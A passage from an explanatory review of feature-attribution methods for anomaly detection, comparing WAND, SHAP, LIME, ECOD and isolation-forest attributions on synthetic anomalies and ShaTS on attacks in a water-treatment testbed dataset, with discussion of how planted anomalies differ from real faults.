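WAND projects the data onto 1,024 random directions and onto each feature separately. Along each direction, it measures how far a point lies from the median, in units of the typical deviation, and counts only the part that exceeds what normal data would produce. The anomaly score combines these excesses. The directions in which a point stands out are its "witnesses". A feature receives a large attribution if it has a large weight in those directions and its value is far from its median. A second version multiplies the slope of the score by the same deviation from the median.

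For the test, Diop generated strongly correlated normal data with 50, 100 or 200 features and altered three or six of them in each anomaly. In some anomalies, the altered features shifted independently. In the others, they moved together in the direction in which they normally vary least, so each value stayed nearly normal but their combination was abnormal, as with the readings (1.5, −1.5) in the two-sensor example.

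The first two results columns give the probability that an altered feature ranks above an unaltered one, where guessing scores 0.5. The third column gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on 33 real datasets. A random ranking scores about 0 on this measure, and the maximum is 1.

| Attribution | Independent shifts | Broken correlations | Insertion minus deletion | Extra queries per explanation |
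|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, witnesses | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0 |
| WAND, slopes | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0 |
| SHAP on WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 | 9,745 |
| LIME on WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 | 600 |
| ECOD, built-in | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 | 0 |
| Isolation forest, built-in | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 | 0 |

Several methods easily find features altered by independent shifts, but none scores above 0.68 on broken correlations. With 100 features, three of them altered, a score of 0.68 means that about 31 of the 97 healthy features rank above a typical altered one, which is too many to tell an engineer where to look. The two-sensor example suggests that broken correlations are harder because the altered readings are unremarkable on their own, and healthy features that normally move with them can appear out of place too.

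ECOD scores each feature by how extreme its value is, without considering correlations. It could barely detect the broken correlations, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.53 compared with 0.91 for WAND. Yet its attributions located the altered features in these points as well as SHAP's did, even though SHAP was explaining a detector that responded to the correlations.

The isolation forest does poorly because its attribution counts how often the splits on a point's path use each feature, with more weight for splits near the top of the tree. An isolation forest picks the feature for each split at random, so every feature has essentially the same expected count, whether or not it is anomalous. The count leaves out how much each split shortens the path, which is what matters. TreeSHAP divides up the path length itself, so this result does not apply to it.

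Diop developed the WAND detector, and some of the choices in these tests favour it. The deletion and insertion tests replace missing features with their medians, and WAND's attributions also measure each feature's deviation from its median. Diop did not try a different replacement, which might change the ranking. Diop also tested each built-in explanation on its own detector, so the 0.629 for WAND and the 0.290 for ECOD measure how two different models respond. The comparison with SHAP and LIME is more direct because those methods explained the same WAND score. WAND's witnesses were at least as faithful as SHAP on 85% of the real datasets.

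SHAP took 230 milliseconds per explanation, LIME took 19 and WAND took 0.04. WAND is faster because it reuses numbers from its scoring step. This would matter in a system that has to explain thousands of alerts. WAND was also about as accurate as the best of the 16 other detectors in the study, so its users would not have to give up accuracy to get the explanations.

### Attacks on a water treatment plant

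Anomalies can be planted in a physical system as well as in a table. The Secure Water Treatment testbed is a small working plant with six processes, built for security research. Its public dataset covers 11 days and includes 36 attacks that manipulated particular sensors, valves or pumps. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) used this dataset to test whether Shapley values can locate the target of an attack.

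Their detector reads the last ten seconds of data from 44 devices. Some devices need several features, so the detector has 690 inputs. The usual approach calculates a Shapley value for each input and then adds up the values for each device. ShaTS instead treats all the inputs from one device as a single player, adding or removing them together, so it needs only 44 Shapley values, however long the time window is. It can also group the inputs by process, which gives six players.

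The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS ranked an attacked device first in 14 of them, compared with 6 for KernelSHAP with values added up afterwards. Their detailed results give slightly lower counts of 13 and 5. ShaTS identified the right process in 19 cases and KernelSHAP in 8. In an attack on one water-quality sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the attribution, while KernelSHAP gave it 17.8% and ranked another sensor slightly higher.

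Part of this advantage may come from better estimates rather than from the grouping. KernelSHAP estimated 690 values from 3,428 feature subsets, about five per value. ShaTS used up to 880 subsets for each of its 44 values. Running KernelSHAP on the same 44 groups would show how much the grouping contributes.

The detailed results also show a pattern that the totals hide:

| Target of the attack | Attacks detected | Attacked device ranked first by ShaTS | Attacked device ranked first by KernelSHAP |
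|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| One valve or pump | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Several devices | 8 | 3 | 2 |

ShaTS identified every sensor that was attacked alone but fewer than half of the valves and pumps. A likely reason is that falsifying a sensor changes that sensor's reading directly, while forcing a valve open or shut also changes water levels and flows elsewhere. In one attack on an inlet valve, ShaTS gave the highest attribution to the level sensor of the tank that the valve fills. That may correctly describe what the detector responded to, but it identifies an effect of the attack instead of its target. In another case, ShaTS identified the wrong valve within the right process.

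The detector also differs from most in this field because Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained it on labelled attacks. They cut the recording into short segments and used the last fifth of each for testing, so parts of the same attack could appear in both the training and test data. The attributions therefore explain how a classifier recognised attacks, some of which it had probably already seen. An unsupervised detector, which knows only normal operation, might respond to more of the side effects and be harder to explain with attributions.

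### How well planted anomalies represent real ones

The result of a test with planted anomalies depends heavily on which kinds the experimenter plants. With Diop's two kinds, SHAP would score 0.86 on average if there were nine independent shifts for every broken correlation, and 0.66 if there were nine broken correlations for every independent shift. Nobody knows the right mixture for a typical factory or bank. Experimenters often alter features independently because it is easy, which favours methods that look at one feature at a time. Takeishi and Kawahara suspected that their own test favoured such methods.

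Real data provide some evidence that this matters. ECOD's attributions beat SHAP's on independent shifts but were much less faithful on the 33 real datasets. Diop takes this to mean that real anomalies rarely consist of separately extreme features. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Diop acknowledges that the deletion and insertion tests on real data show only consistency with the detector's score.

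Editing a stored record also differs from a real fault because changing one number leaves the others as they were. In a working plant the other measurements respond, and ShaTS did much worse when the attack was on a valve or pump than when it only falsified a sensor. A simulator could reproduce these responses if the experimenter alters the cause and lets the rest of the system react before recording the data. This would bring the test closer to a real fault, but only as close as the simulator is to the real system.

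Planting an anomaly in the data also guarantees that the right answer is one of the features. The cause of a real anomaly may be missing from the data. The energy model in India had no feature for public holidays, so the best available explanation was that a Thursday resembled a weekend. In the water plant, one of the attacked valves, MV504, was not among the detector's inputs, so ShaTS could not identify it. ShaTS gave the most credit, 13.9% of the total, to a pressure sensor in the same process. Attribution spread this thinly might be a sign that the cause is outside the data, but ShaTS also gave only 9.1% to a pump that it identified correctly.
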